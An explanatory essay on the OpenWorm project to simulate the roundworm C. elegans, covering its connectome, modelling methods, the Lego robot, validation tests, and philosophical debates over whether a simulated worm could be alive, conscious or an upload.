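# OpenWorm and questions of digital minds, uploading and moral status

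## What is OpenWorm, and how did it enter the debate about digital minds?

OpenWorm is an open-science project, begun in 2011, whose volunteers are trying to build a computer model of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, cell by cell. The worm is about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 959 body cells, of which 302 are neurons. The project entered the debate about digital minds because it looked like the first place where anyone might copy a whole nervous system into a computer, though its founders had not set out to answer questions about minds. In 2014 one of the co-founders connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a Lego robot, and journalists reported that scientists had uploaded a worm's mind.

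Whether that description was fair depends on some terms that people often use loosely. A *simulation* is a computer model that reproduces some of a system's behaviour, by whatever means. An *emulation* is a simulation that does this by copying the system's relevant internal workings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that never went into the diary, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. An *upload* is an emulation of a particular animal or person that supposedly carries over that individual's mind. *Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A being has *moral status* if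 its interests count for their own sake.

### The worm and its wiring diagram

In 1986 John White and colleagues in Cambridge published the worm's *connectome*, the first map of which neurons connect to which in any animal. *Is This Virtual Worm the First Sign of the Singularity?*, Portside's repost of a 2013 Atlantic article, describes how Nichol Thomson cut worms into some 20,000 very thin slices for the electron microscope and Eileen Southgate then traced every nerve cell by eye from one image to the next. The work took thirteen years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the map held about 5,000 chemical synapses (junctions where one cell releases a substance that acts on the next), 600 gap junctions, which pass current directly, and 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle.

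White's team pieced the map together from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. The map therefore represents the species rather than any particular worm, and a simulation that relies on it is a *generic model*, not a copy of an individual.

The map also lacks *synaptic weights*, which describe how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. They are missing because the map was made with electron microscopy, which works only on dead, sliced tissue. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 essay by a researcher in the field, explains that such images can show where a synapse is but not how strong it is or how a cell's membrane stores charge. For decades, the only way to learn those things was to place electrodes on individual living neurons, at most about three at a time. David Dalrymple, then an MIT graduate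 student with his own worm project, raised this as a limitation of OpenWorm in 2013.

Biologists have since found partial substitutes. For example, a 2019 remapping estimated the strength of each synapse from the number of consecutive slices it spanned. But a synapse's size does not show whether it excites or inhibits, and signals also travel by other routes. When experimenters activated neurons in living worms with light and watched how other cells responded, the signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy. Zanichelli and colleagues attributed this to chemical signalling outside the synapses.

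### From a tweet to a virtual body

On 1 January 2010 the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted at the Whole Brain Catalog, a project that pooled data on mouse brains. His new year's resolution was to simulate the whole *C. elegans* brain. Stephen Larson, a doctoral student in San Diego and one of the Catalog's founders, replied, offering to help and asking how Idili planned to do it.

Little came of this for a year. According to OpenWorm's own history, Larson pitched the idea in a five-minute talk in August 2010, and in January 2011 Larson, Idili and another software engineer, Matteo Cantarelli, agreed over Skype to start a project. Timothy Busbice, who had answered Larson's call for volunteers, became a co-founder. Two Russian researchers who already had a worm simulation, CyberElegans, joined the same month. OpenWorm now acknowledges that the CyberElegans prototype had 302 identical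 neurons and that nobody had validated it against experimental data.

The project's approach is to model the cells and let the behaviour come out of them, with no script for what the worm should do. OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two main components. For the neurons, the modellers use the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which treat a cell's membrane as an electrical circuit. In outline:

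$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = I - \sum_k g_k\,(V - E_k)$$

Here *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the current arriving from other cells. Each term in the sum is the current through one type of ion channel, a pore that lets charged atoms through. The factor *g* measures how far channels of that type are open, which changes with the voltage, and *E* is the voltage at which their current stops. A computer solves the equation for every neuron in tiny time steps. Most worm neurons pass on graded voltages rather than the all-or-nothing pulses familiar from human brains, but the same equations can describe both.

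OpenWorm simulates the physics of the worm's body by representing its tissues and the surrounding liquid as a large number of particles, about 100,000 in current plans, each pushing and pulling on its neighbours. Motor neurons activate the model's muscles, which pull on the particles and bend the body against the liquid. This takes a lot of computation. In *Building A Digital Worm Is Harder (And More Important)*, an early 2014 report by San Diego's public broadcaster KPBS, Larson showed a clip of about a second of the worm's movement that had taken close to two days to calculate.

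The missing weights remain a problem for this method. OpenWorm addresses it by generating many candidate models with different values for the unknown quantities and keeping those that match experimental data. The project expects more than one set of values to match the data, so a model could crawl correctly with connection strengths that no real worm has.

### The Lego robot

Busbice wanted to know whether the wiring alone, without any of the biology inside the cells, would produce worm-like behaviour, so his robot used neither the Hodgkin–Huxley equations nor the particle body.

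The robot was a Lego Mindstorms EV3 with a sonar, a sound sensor, two touch sensors and two driven wheels. Each sensor stood in for a group of the worm's sensory neurons. When the sonar detected an obstacle within 20 centimetres, the software stimulated the neurons that respond to touch on the worm's nose. The robot had no chemical sensor to detect food, so a sound louder than 40 decibels, such as a whistle, stimulated the food-sensing neurons. The touch sensors corresponded to neurons that detect contact near the front and rear of the body.

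Busbice ran a separate copy of one small program for each neuron, and the copies sent each other numbers as messages. Busbice's own account, *details of c elgans neurorobotics* (2022), explains that the weight of a connection is its number of synapses. If neuron A has three synapses onto neuron B, then A sends B the value 3 each time it fires. Connections that use the neurotransmitter GABA, which Busbice assumed to be inhibitory, carry negative values. Each neuron adds up the values it receives, and Busbice set the firing threshold at 15 for every neuron. A neuron that receives 6, then −2, then 12 in quick succession goes from 6 to 4 to 16, so it fires, sends its own values onward and returns to zero. It also returns to zero after 200 milliseconds without a message. Busbice thus based the weights on synapse counts, without any measurement of how strong the connections are in a living worm.

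Motor neurons sent their values to the worm's 95 body muscles. The software added up the values on each side of the body, and the two sums set the speeds of the left and right wheels. A real worm crawls by bending towards its back and its belly in turn, and adding up the values by side discards that motion.

Sound set the robot moving forward. The video that made it famous shows it approaching a wall, stopping, backing up and turning to a new angle. Busbice stresses in *What is Connectomic AI?* (2022) that no line of code instructed it to do any of this, and that it never repeated the steps in exactly the same way. In a chapter for O'Reilly Media's *BioCoder #5* (2014), Busbice concluded that, at least for simpler animals, the question of whether wiring alone gives rise to behaviour had been answered with "a resounding yes".

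The best evidence for that conclusion is two tests in which Busbice disabled particular neurons in the model and saw changes like those biologists had seen after destroying the same neurons in live worms. These results depend on the particular wiring in a way that backing off from a wall may not. But Busbice also reported that pressing the front touch sensor sent the robot forward and pressing the rear one sent it backward, whereas a living worm backs away from a touch on the head. The response to a hard touch at the rear was at first too weak, so Busbice raised the relevant weights to 20 by hand, and conceded that this was closer to forcing the behaviour than to representing the biology. Busbice says the model leaves out neuropeptides, the different ion channels, the difference between chemical synapses and gap junctions, and the length of the neurons, some of which run the length of the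 body.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. The researchers connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly's body. Like Busbice, they based the connection weights on synapse counts and their signs on each neuron's transmitter. They then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically, but they argue that this revealed nothing about worms or flies, and that a randomly connected network could have worked equally well in place of the worm connectome. Busbice's robot had no trained translator, so this criticism does not fully apply. But the criticism does suggest scrambling the worm's wiring to see whether the robot still backs away from walls, a test Busbice did not report.

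### How the press told it

CNN's *Scientists upload a worm's mind into a Lego robot* opened with the idea that people might one day upload their brains to a computer. Smithsonian magazine's *We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body* began with digital immortality, but mentioned that the model simplified how neurons fire. Steadman's (2014) New Statesman article, *Is a worm's brain in a Lego robot alive, or just creepy?*, called the robot "an accurate copy of a worm's brain" in a machine body and asked whether a person whose brain survived in a mechanical body would still be the same person. Within weeks of the video's spread, a robot with four sensors and two motors had become a test case for life, personal identity and uploading. Philosophers also discussed it, including Jonathan Birch, who works on the sentience of animals and machines.

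Larson was much more careful. The team had the correct number of neurons, Larson told CNN, and had connected them in "roughly the same way" as in the animal, but had left a lot out and made many assumptions. Larson put the project at "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be. This interview estimate had no stated measure behind it, but it is hard to reconcile with a headline about a finished upload. Larson also described the robot as a "left-field" suggestion from a contributor who had reused OpenWorm's material, and pointed out that a rigid robot on wheels falls short of the worm's anatomy. Before the robot appeared, KPBS had asked whether a sufficiently accurate digital worm would be alive. Larson declined to say, calling it "a philosophical question".

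By the definitions above, the robot was a rough simulation. Busbice had copied the pattern of the worm's connections but very little of what its cells do with the signals.

### Where the project stands

OpenWorm's main model can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of 2025, it could not yet reproduce the worm's other behaviours, such as following chemical and temperature gradients or learning. The limitation they single out as critical is that signals in the model travel from the nervous system to the body but not back. Electrode recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers base the others on related channels in other species.

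In 2024, another group, Zhao and colleagues, introduced BAAIWorm, which connects a simulated nervous system and body in a closed loop. It builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes and body model, and its worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. The model has 136 neurons, fewer than half as many as a real worm. The group checked five of them against electrode recordings and used an optimisation procedure to choose synapse properties to reproduce recorded brain activity. No simulation yet accounts for neuropeptides.

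An essayist in Asterisk found that OpenWorm had made no substantial progress in ten years towards a truly scientific simulation of the worm's whole brain. The essayist attributes this to a lack of data, which seems right given how little anyone could measure in living worms when the project began. The volunteers have kept working, though, and OpenWorm's recent updates include a toolbox that brings together the various connectome datasets, an overhaul of the simulation software, and a prototype that uses language models to help constrain and check models of the worm.

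In February 2026, OpenWorm drew up a roadmap from the present 302-neuron simulation to a complete worm of 959 cells (OpenWorm, 2026). A preview of the new OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows about 18 months for this and sets numerical targets for the model. When OpenWorm posted the roadmap, it had published one of the roughly two dozen design documents the work depends on, and the others were still in draft. The preview also lists two critical maintainer roles as vacant. It answers "Yes!" to whether OpenWorm simulates everything the real worm does, including finding food, mating and laying eggs, but then explains that the project currently simulates crawling. Sensory responses, the gut and egg-laying are still to come.

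## Is a simulated worm a worm?

Suppose OpenWorm completes its roadmap, and a worm of 959 simulated cells crawls, feeds and lays eggs on a screen. Asking whether it is a worm could mean asking whether it behaves and works like one, whether it is alive, or whether it has whatever mental life worms have, if they have any. These questions can have different answers. An anaesthetised worm is alive but does not behave like one, and an animator could draw a worm that moves just like a real one but has no internal workings.

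### Does it behave and work like a worm?

Larson pictured this problem as a graph. The horizontal axis shows biological realism, or how closely the model's cells function like real cells. The vertical axis shows behavioural realism, or how closely the whole model wiggles, responds to chemicals and reproduces like a real worm. The animator's worm belongs at the top left, and an emulation would have to be at the top right. According to Portside, Larson's difficulty was that nobody knew how much biological realism a model needed to achieve a given amount of behavioural realism.

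OpenWorm's *DD010* (2026), the design document for the project's tests, sets targets on both axes. For behaviour, the model's speed and the length, frequency and depth of its body waves must come within 15 per cent of the averages for real worms. A real worm crawls at about 0.2 millimetres per second, so a model would pass on speed if it crawled at between 0.17 and 0.23. This tolerance seems reasonable because healthy worms typically vary by 15 to 25 per cent on such measures.

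For the nervous system, the plan is to run the model for 60 simulated seconds without any stimulus and calculate how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together. This gives a table of 302 rows and 302 columns, which OpenWorm will compare with a table from real worms. If *x* is the model's value for a pair of neurons and *y* is the recorded value, the score is the correlation between the two tables:

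$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages, and the sums run over all pairs. A model passes if *r* is above 0.5. *r*² is the share of the variance in the recorded values that a straight-line prediction from the model's values explains. Since 0.5² is 0.25, a model that barely passes leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained. It could also get the size of every value wrong, because halving all the model's values would not change *r*.

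Some of the unexplained variance is noise that no model could predict. OpenWorm's *How We Know It's Working* puts the correlation between separate recordings of real worms at 0.6 to 0.8, and describes 0.5 as approaching the limit of what the data allow. Correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 mean that one real recording leaves between 36 and 64 per cent of the variance in another unexplained, compared with 75 per cent for the model. The pass mark of 0.5 is close to the bottom of the range for real worms but well below the top.

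A more serious problem is that the planned comparison doesn't match the data. OpenWorm describes the recordings as covering all 302 neurons during spontaneous activity. But they come from the light-activation experiments described earlier, in which Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*) stimulated one neuron at a time in 113 immobilised worms. They used stimulation because a correlation between two neurons' activity does not show which neuron drives the other. Their atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head and leaves out the 114 neurons elsewhere in the body.

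A like-for-like test would also activate the model's neurons one by one, and it would probably be much harder to pass. When Randi and colleagues used the connectome to simulate their own experiment, the predicted responses fitted the measurements worse than guessing the average response for every pair of neurons. The fit was still poor after they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to suit the data.

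OpenWorm has yet to automate any of these tests. Its roadmap already describes the current model's movement as within 15 per cent of real worms, but also lists the software for checking this as broken. The run it describes lasts 15 milliseconds. A real worm takes about two seconds to complete one wave of its body, so the run covers less than 1 per cent of a wave, during which the worm would advance about 3 thousandths of a millimetre. That seems too short to measure the rhythm of crawling.

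### Why a model can pass for the wrong reasons

Even a model that passed could work quite differently from a worm, because more than one set of connection strengths will fit the data, as OpenWorm expects. For example, a sensory neuron might connect to a second neuron, which connects to a muscle. If each connection multiplies the signal by its strength, and the muscle receives six times the original signal, the two strengths could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. In the last case both connections are inhibitory rather than excitatory, but someone watching only the muscle couldn't tell. A model of the whole worm has thousands of unknown strengths and far fewer measured behaviours from which to determine them.

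Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, showed this with a small circuit that steers the worm towards salt. They took the connections from the connectome and found the missing strengths with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many settings, keeps those that steer best, varies them and repeats. Of 100 searches, 27 produced circuits that steered very well, and these did not all work in the same way. In a later paper on the same behaviour, *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk*, 108 of 300 evolved circuits succeeded. Since real worms differ from one another too, there may be no single correct set of strengths.

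One way to narrow the range is to record from inside the cells, but detailed recordings exist for only about 7 of the worm's 118 classes of neuron, according to OpenWorm. For the others, the project plans to check that each model cell has the electrical currents expected from the genes active in the real cell.

Another way is to damage the model and see whether it fails as a real worm does. Without its touch neurons, for example, it should stop responding to a gentle touch. OpenWorm plans a set of such tests, and a model passes if its behaviour changes in the right direction in at least 70 per cent of them. A related test turns off neuropeptides in the model and compares the effect with that of a mutation that stops worms releasing them. The pass mark is a correlation of 0.3, which leaves 91 per cent of the variance unexplained. These tests give the best evidence of whether a model works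 like a worm, since a model with the wrong mechanism is much less likely to fail in the same way as a worm. Yet OpenWorm will at first treat the damage tests as advisory, so contributors could still make changes that cause the model to fail them.

### The digital sphinx

The digital sphinx, the virtual fly with a worm's connectome, shows that a simulation can behave like an animal without sharing its biology. Brunton and colleagues rushed out their paper in early 2026 after Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts an artificial neural network by trial and error to raise a score. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded that the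 result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Brunton and colleagues deliberately built a wrong model, connecting a worm's neural network to a fly's body. The body had 148 sensors that reported the angles and movements of its joints. The researchers connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that normally detects chemicals might receive a signal about the angle of a leg. They left the worm's network untrained and trained only the artificial network that drove the 42 motors in the fly's six legs. They scored that network on how closely the joints' movements matched those of real walking flies.

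While the fly walked realistically, the worm's neurons showed a regular rhythm, but only because the moving legs kept stimulating them. Brunton and colleagues concluded that a model can match an animal's behaviour without matching its biology.

The journal eLife published Brunton and colleagues' paper, along with its reviews, in August 2026. The editors rated the work valuable and the evidence for the basic claim solid, but asked for more extensive analysis. One reviewer pointed out that the researchers had not tested their claim that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's. Two others doubted that the worm's wiring was irrelevant. Worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's connectome may have helped, and it might have done worse at a task such as navigating by sight.

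*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on the first objection. Nichele used worm connectomes in a similar way, as fixed networks whose output a small trained network interpreted. Randomised networks of the same size often did better. But the tasks did not include walking, and the results depended heavily on how Nichele set up the networks.

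One reviewer also asked how anyone could have spotted the problem if the researchers had used a fly's brain and connected the sensors properly. The walking alone would not have revealed it. Behaviour is evidence that a model works like the animal only if a model that works differently would be unlikely to produce it. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{behaviour, if the model works like the animal})}{P(\text{behaviour, if it does not})}$$

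If a powerful trained network can make almost anything walk, a model will almost certainly walk whether or not it accurately reproduces the animal's nervous system, so walking is hardly evidence of accuracy. Responding correctly to damage its builders had never trained it on would be much stronger evidence, because an inaccurate model would be far less likely to do that.

The sphinx does not discredit OpenWorm's crawling either, because OpenWorm's model has no trained network between the motor neurons and the muscles. However, OpenWorm's roadmap includes a later phase of automatically tuning the model's parameters to improve its scores on the planned tests. After that, good scores will be weaker evidence unless the project excludes some tests from the tuning.

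### Is it alive?

In the interview that Portside reprinted, Larson suggested that living systems are molecular systems, far from equilibrium, that carry out particular physical patterns and can sustain themselves over time. "Far from equilibrium" means that they would run down without constant energy and materials, as a worm does when it cannot eat. Larson also stated the criterion more briefly as "living systems are those which self sustain".

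Biologists have already written a program that calculates metabolism, which is a good test of this criterion. In 2012 Markus Covert's laboratory at Stanford simulated a whole cell of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. OpenWorm describes the simulation as a possible precedent for its own later work. The program has 28 parts, which cover metabolism, DNA replication, cell division and other processes, and it predicted with 79 per cent accuracy which genes the bacterium needs to survive.

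The program calculates how a bacterium sustains itself, but it does not sustain itself. The simulated cell takes up nutrients, which are numbers in the computer, and uses them to grow. If the cell starves, the computer keeps running, and if somebody cuts the power, the cell stops no matter how much simulated sugar it has.

By Larson's full criterion, the simulated bacterium is not alive, because it is not a molecular system that maintains itself. The same would be true of a perfect simulation of a worm. The shorter version leaves more room for argument, since one could say that the cell sustains itself within its simulated surroundings. But everything that really keeps it going, including the electricity supply, is outside those surroundings. The criterion does not exclude all artificial life, since a machine that gathered its own energy and repaired its own parts might meet it.

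OpenWorm's model is further from life than the bacterium program. Its planned targets for the feeding organ and the gut are rhythms (three to four pumps a second and one defecation about every 50 seconds), not amounts of food digested.

If consciousness depends on biological processes, then the fact that the model is not alive matters to whether it could have a mind. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel 2026) associates views of this kind with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Ned Block. Others think that something could have a mind without being alive.

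### Does it have a worm's mind?

In Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter*, three scholars disagree about whether a simulated animal could feel pain, with OpenWorm as the example. The article is undated, but in it Larson guesses that a virtual fly, including the wiring diagram, is about two decades away. The article must therefore have been written well before 2024, when researchers published a wiring diagram of the fly's whole brain.

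Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist in Montreal, was sure that a simulated worm could not feel pain. He compared a simulated animal to a simulated waterfall: "a real waterfall is wet. A simulated waterfall is just squiggles." In his view, a computer program is a set of rules for turning some symbols into others, and following the rules takes no understanding or feeling, whether the program simulates the weather or a worm. A simulated worm that recoiled from acid would only look as if it were in pain.

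The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had been arguing with Harnad about this for decades, replied that behaviour should matter. People born unable to feel pain leave their hands on hot stoves, which is one reason to believe them when they say they feel nothing. Dennett thought that a sufficiently complex model "would be not importantly different from the real thing". Jeffrey Lichtman, a Harvard professor also interviewed for the article, went further. He regarded pain as one form of the harm avoidance found throughout the animal kingdom, and suspected, with some surprise, that even an equation "in some sense feels pain" if it behaves that way.

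Dennett's example treats behaviour as evidence of pain, whereas Lichtman's remark comes close to equating the two. Lichtman needs this stronger premise to reach a conclusion about equations, but it would seem to imply that microbes feel pain, since they also move away from harm, and perhaps that the animator's worm would too if it writhed convincingly. Dennett's premise is easier to accept but gives weaker support for pain in a simulation. A person's reaction to a hot stove is informative because people have similar nervous systems. Programmers who built a model to reproduce an animal's reactions would expect to see those reactions whether or not the model felt anything. Dennett's condition that the model be sufficiently complex suggests that its internal workings also matter.

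Functionalists hold that mental states depend on what they do in a system, not on what the system is made of. They reply to Harnad that a simulation can reproduce some properties of the thing it simulates. A computer simulating a pocket calculator that adds 7 and 5 really does add 7 and 5. Wetness depends on what water is made of, but addition depends only on carrying out the right steps. The waterfall example shows that simulating something does not always reproduce its properties. Harnad can conclude from it that a simulated worm feels nothing only if he also assumes that feeling is like wetness, and functionalists have to assume that feeling is like addition.

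Functionalists often defend their view with a thought experiment in which a tiny device replaces one of a worm's neurons and responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The other cells receive the same signals as before, so the worm carries on as normal. The replacement is then repeated for all 302 neurons. If the worm had feelings to begin with, at what point did they disappear? The thought experiment makes functionalism more plausible, but it doesn't rule out a critic's reply that the feelings might fade gradually while the behaviour stayed the same.

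Functionalists need not think that OpenWorm's current model has a worm's mental life. The model's 302 neurons are identical and receive no signals from its body, so it leaves out much of what a worm's nervous system does. It is unclear how much a better model would have to copy. Randi and colleagues found that some signals outside the synapses, probably carried by neuropeptides, act in less than a second. Functionalism alone does not settle whether a model without these signals would lack something that matters to the worm's mind or only a detail.

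Supporters of neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory reject the functionalist premise for a different reason from Harnad's. They think consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. In a worm, neurons physically act on one another. In an ordinary computer simulating the worm, the connection between two neurons is a number in memory, and the processor works through the equations a few at a time. The chip's wiring is the same whether it is running the simulation or a spreadsheet. According to the theory, any consciousness in the computer would therefore depend on the chip's structure, not the worm's.

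Schwitzgebel notes that the theory implies that some existing AI systems are already slightly conscious, and that engineers could easily design others with far more consciousness. On this theory, 302 electronic neurons physically connected as in the worm could in principle be as conscious as the worm, but the same network running as software on a laptop would not be. The theory therefore depends on the premise that physical structure can affect consciousness without affecting behaviour. Functionalists find that hard to accept, and no behavioural test could settle the disagreement, because the two versions would behave identically.

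Schwitzgebel argues that neither introspection nor near-future science will show which features are essential to consciousness. If he is right, better worm models will not end this dispute. Each improvement should make a functionalist more willing to accept that the model has whatever mental life a worm has, but it would give Harnad no reason to change his position. A supporter of integrated information theory would still want to know what kind of computer the model was running on.

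## What would it mean to upload a worm?

Even if a simulated worm had a real worm's mental life, it would not follow that anybody had uploaded a worm. "We have uploaded a worm" might mean only that a computer is running a model of the species. It might also mean that the model matches one particular worm, including its connection strengths and whatever it had learned, or that this worm lives on in the computer.

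OpenWorm's model is generic, so it could not be an upload of any particular worm. A model built from many animals' data could run perfectly without matching any one of them. Even if a model did match a particular worm in every detail, it could be only a copy of that worm.

### Kaufman's test

The blogger Jeff Kaufman wrote *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) in reply to a report that scientists had uploaded a roundworm. He pointed out that nobody could read the synaptic weights or the neurons' firing thresholds from a living worm. Worms can learn that a certain temperature means food, and then seek out that temperature. Since they do this without growing new neurons or connections, Kaufman reasoned that they must be changing the weights. The existing simulations kept the weights fixed, so they could not learn, and none took its weights from an individual worm.

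Kaufman also proposed a test of progress. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and another group to respond in the opposite way. They would then scan all the worms, build a model from each scan, and check whether each model responds as its worm did.

Biologists already have methods suitable for the training. *C. elegans* is mildly attracted to butanone, a smell that some bacteria give off. *Insulin Signaling and Dietary Restriction Differentially Influence the Decline of Learning* describes how feeding hungry worms around butanone makes them more attracted to it. In *Sleep is required to consolidate odor memory and remodel olfactory synapses*, researchers repeatedly exposed worms to butanone without food, and the worms learned to ignore it. The memory lasted up to 24 hours, so the worms would have to be preserved within that time.

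Suppose researchers train ten worms to approach butanone and ten to ignore it, and then build twenty models. A model scores a point if it responds to simulated butanone as its own worm was trained to. A generic model that always approaches will score exactly 10 out of 20, because it will be right about one group and wrong about the other. Models that respond at random will also average 10, but will sometimes do better by luck. The chance that they score 18 or more is

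$$\frac{\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}}=\frac{190+20+1}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.0002$$

or about 0.02 per cent. A score of 18 would therefore be strong evidence that the scans had captured something that differed between the two groups of worms.

The models might differ for reasons other than memory, though, such as hunger if only one group had eaten. Testing other smells would help to check this. Learning to ignore butanone did not change the real worms' attraction to two other odours, so it should not change the models' attraction to them either. The modellers could also cheat without meaning to. If they noticed that a certain synapse was smaller in one group, they could set a generic model's response accordingly, and it would pass without copying how the worm remembers. To prevent this, they should settle their method in advance and not know how each worm was trained.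 Kaufman also requires that the simulated worms be able to learn, which would help to rule out such shortcuts.

A pass would support the claim that a model matches its worm, but only in one respect. The same model might match any other worm with the same training equally well. In a stricter test, researchers would try to match the ten models in a group to the ten worms by their behaviour. Random matching would get one right on average.

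Even a perfect score on the stricter test would not show that a worm had survived in its model, because researchers could run the same model on two computers and both copies would pass.

### Memory in frozen worms

Kaufman's test assumes that a worm's memories leave traces that outlast the activity of its nervous system. The most direct evidence for this comes from Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco's *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015). They wiped benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds, on the lid of the newly hatched worms' dish every hour for eight hours. Worms that are exposed to a smell at this age can remain more attracted to it as adults.

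A day later, the researchers vitrified some of the worms, cooling them so fast in liquid nitrogen that the water in their bodies turned to a glass-like solid instead of ice. They warmed the worms half an hour later, and nearly all survived. Once the worms were adults, the researchers placed them in the middle of a dish with benzaldehyde at one end and scored their positions from −6 to +6. The average was 1.34 for untrained worms that had never been frozen and 4.23 for trained ones. The scores of vitrified trained worms did not differ significantly from those of trained worms that had not been vitrified. The same was true of worms the researchers froze slowly and kept at −80 °C for two weeks, although only about a fifth of those survived.

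Liquid nitrogen brings most chemical reactions almost to a halt, so the memory cannot have depended on uninterrupted electrical activity. Something in the worm's physical structure must have preserved it. But the experiment could not show whether that was a change in the synapses or a chemical change inside the cells. This matters for uploading because an electron microscope might reveal a change in the synapses but miss a chemical one. The researchers tested the memory by observing the revived worms' behavior and did not try to read it from a scan.

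The result also needs independent replication. Vita-More (2015) says in *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Simple Animals* that the funding came from Alcor, an organisation that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them. Barranco, Cabo-Ruiz and Risco (2023), in *Use of fine capillaries for cryopreservation of Caenorhabditis elegans by vitrification*, again reported that long-term memory survived and thought that the connectome probably did too, but Barranco had worked on both studies. In October 2026, Radomski and Vita-More acknowledged in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* that nobody had independently replicated the original finding.

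### Copies and originals

The revived worm is surely the one that went into the liquid nitrogen, because it has the same body. An upload doesn't have the original's body, so it is harder to say whether it is the same worm. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, explains the difficulty by distinguishing qualitative from numerical identity. A perfect identical twin would be *qualitatively* identical to you, because it would have exactly the same qualities, but not *numerically* identical, because there would be two of you. If someone killed you, you would be dead even if the twin lived on.

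Laboratory worms of the same strain are almost clones, and their neurons are laid out in the same way. Yet nobody thinks a worm lives on because there is another just like it in the dish, so it is unclear why one just like it in a computer would let it live on.

Chalmers develops this into an argument that the original would not survive an upload. Suppose a scanner could read everything relevant from a worm without harming it. This would leave a worm in the dish and a model on the computer, and we would naturally say the original was the one in the dish. Now suppose the scanner destroys the worm as it reads it. The model is exactly the same as before, so it is hard to see how the worm's death could turn it into the original.

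One reply is that an individual survives as whatever continues it most closely. The model would then be the original only if the worm in the dish had died. But this makes the worm's survival depend on whether something else exists, which Chalmers notes many people will find unacceptable.

Running two copies makes the problem worse. If copies A and B were both the original worm, they would be a single worm. But researchers could feed A and starve B, so they are distinct. At most one of them can be the original, and nothing about either copy makes it the better candidate.

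In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered a similar case in which the two halves of a person's brain go into different bodies and both work well. Parfit thought that neither of the resulting people was identical to the original. But both would be connected to the original by psychological links such as memory and character, a relation Parfit called R. He thought that R, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. By this reasoning, two uploads of a person could both preserve what matters in survival, even though neither would be that person. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, similarly concedes that uploading does not preserve the particular individual, but argues that preserving the type may be worth that loss.

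Chalmers also gives an argument on the other side, based on the thought experiment of replacing neurons one by one. Suppose one neuron is replaced every hour. It seems absurd that losing a single neuron could make the worm a different worm. But if it is the same worm after each replacement, it is the same worm after all 302, nearly thirteen days later. And if it can survive a replacement that takes days, it should also be able to survive one that takes a second. Critics can answer that identity comes in degrees, so many small losses add up, or that the worm survives only because it passes through the intermediate stages. Chalmers is fairly confident that people could survive gradual uploading but unsure about sudden uploading.

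Chalmers and Parfit were writing about people, and only part of what they say applies to worms. The argument about two copies does, because it depends only on the logic of identity and would work equally well for ships. Relation R is harder to apply, because a worm has few psychological links to preserve. It may remember a smell, but it has no plans or sense of its own past. It seems more natural to think of a worm as an organism that dies when its body does.

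Chalmers observes that when a ship's planks are gradually replaced, whether it remains the same ship seems partly a question about words, whereas a person's survival seems a deeper matter. If worms feel nothing, their case is like the ship's, and once we know what the model copied and what happened to the body, there is nothing more to discover about whether the worm survived. If worms have experiences, there may be a further question about whether the model's experiences are the original worm's.

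### Does OpenWorm's slow progress count against uploading?

In *The Simulation That Failed*, Jon Cogburn and Emily Beck Cogburn argue that uploading rests on functionalism, since it assumes that copying the right structure will also copy the mind. If structure were enough, they say, *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to simulate, because its nervous system is tiny and was mapped long ago. Since the simulations have failed, they conclude that uploading a human is almost certainly impossible and that functionalism is probably mistaken.

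This argument is flawed because wiring is only part of the structure that functionalists care about. As the Cogburns describe it, the functionalist approach is to copy the connectome, preserve the synaptic weights and simulate the signalling. OpenWorm had the connectome but lacked most of the data on synaptic weights and signalling. Its failure shows that a wiring diagram is not enough, which a functionalist can readily accept.

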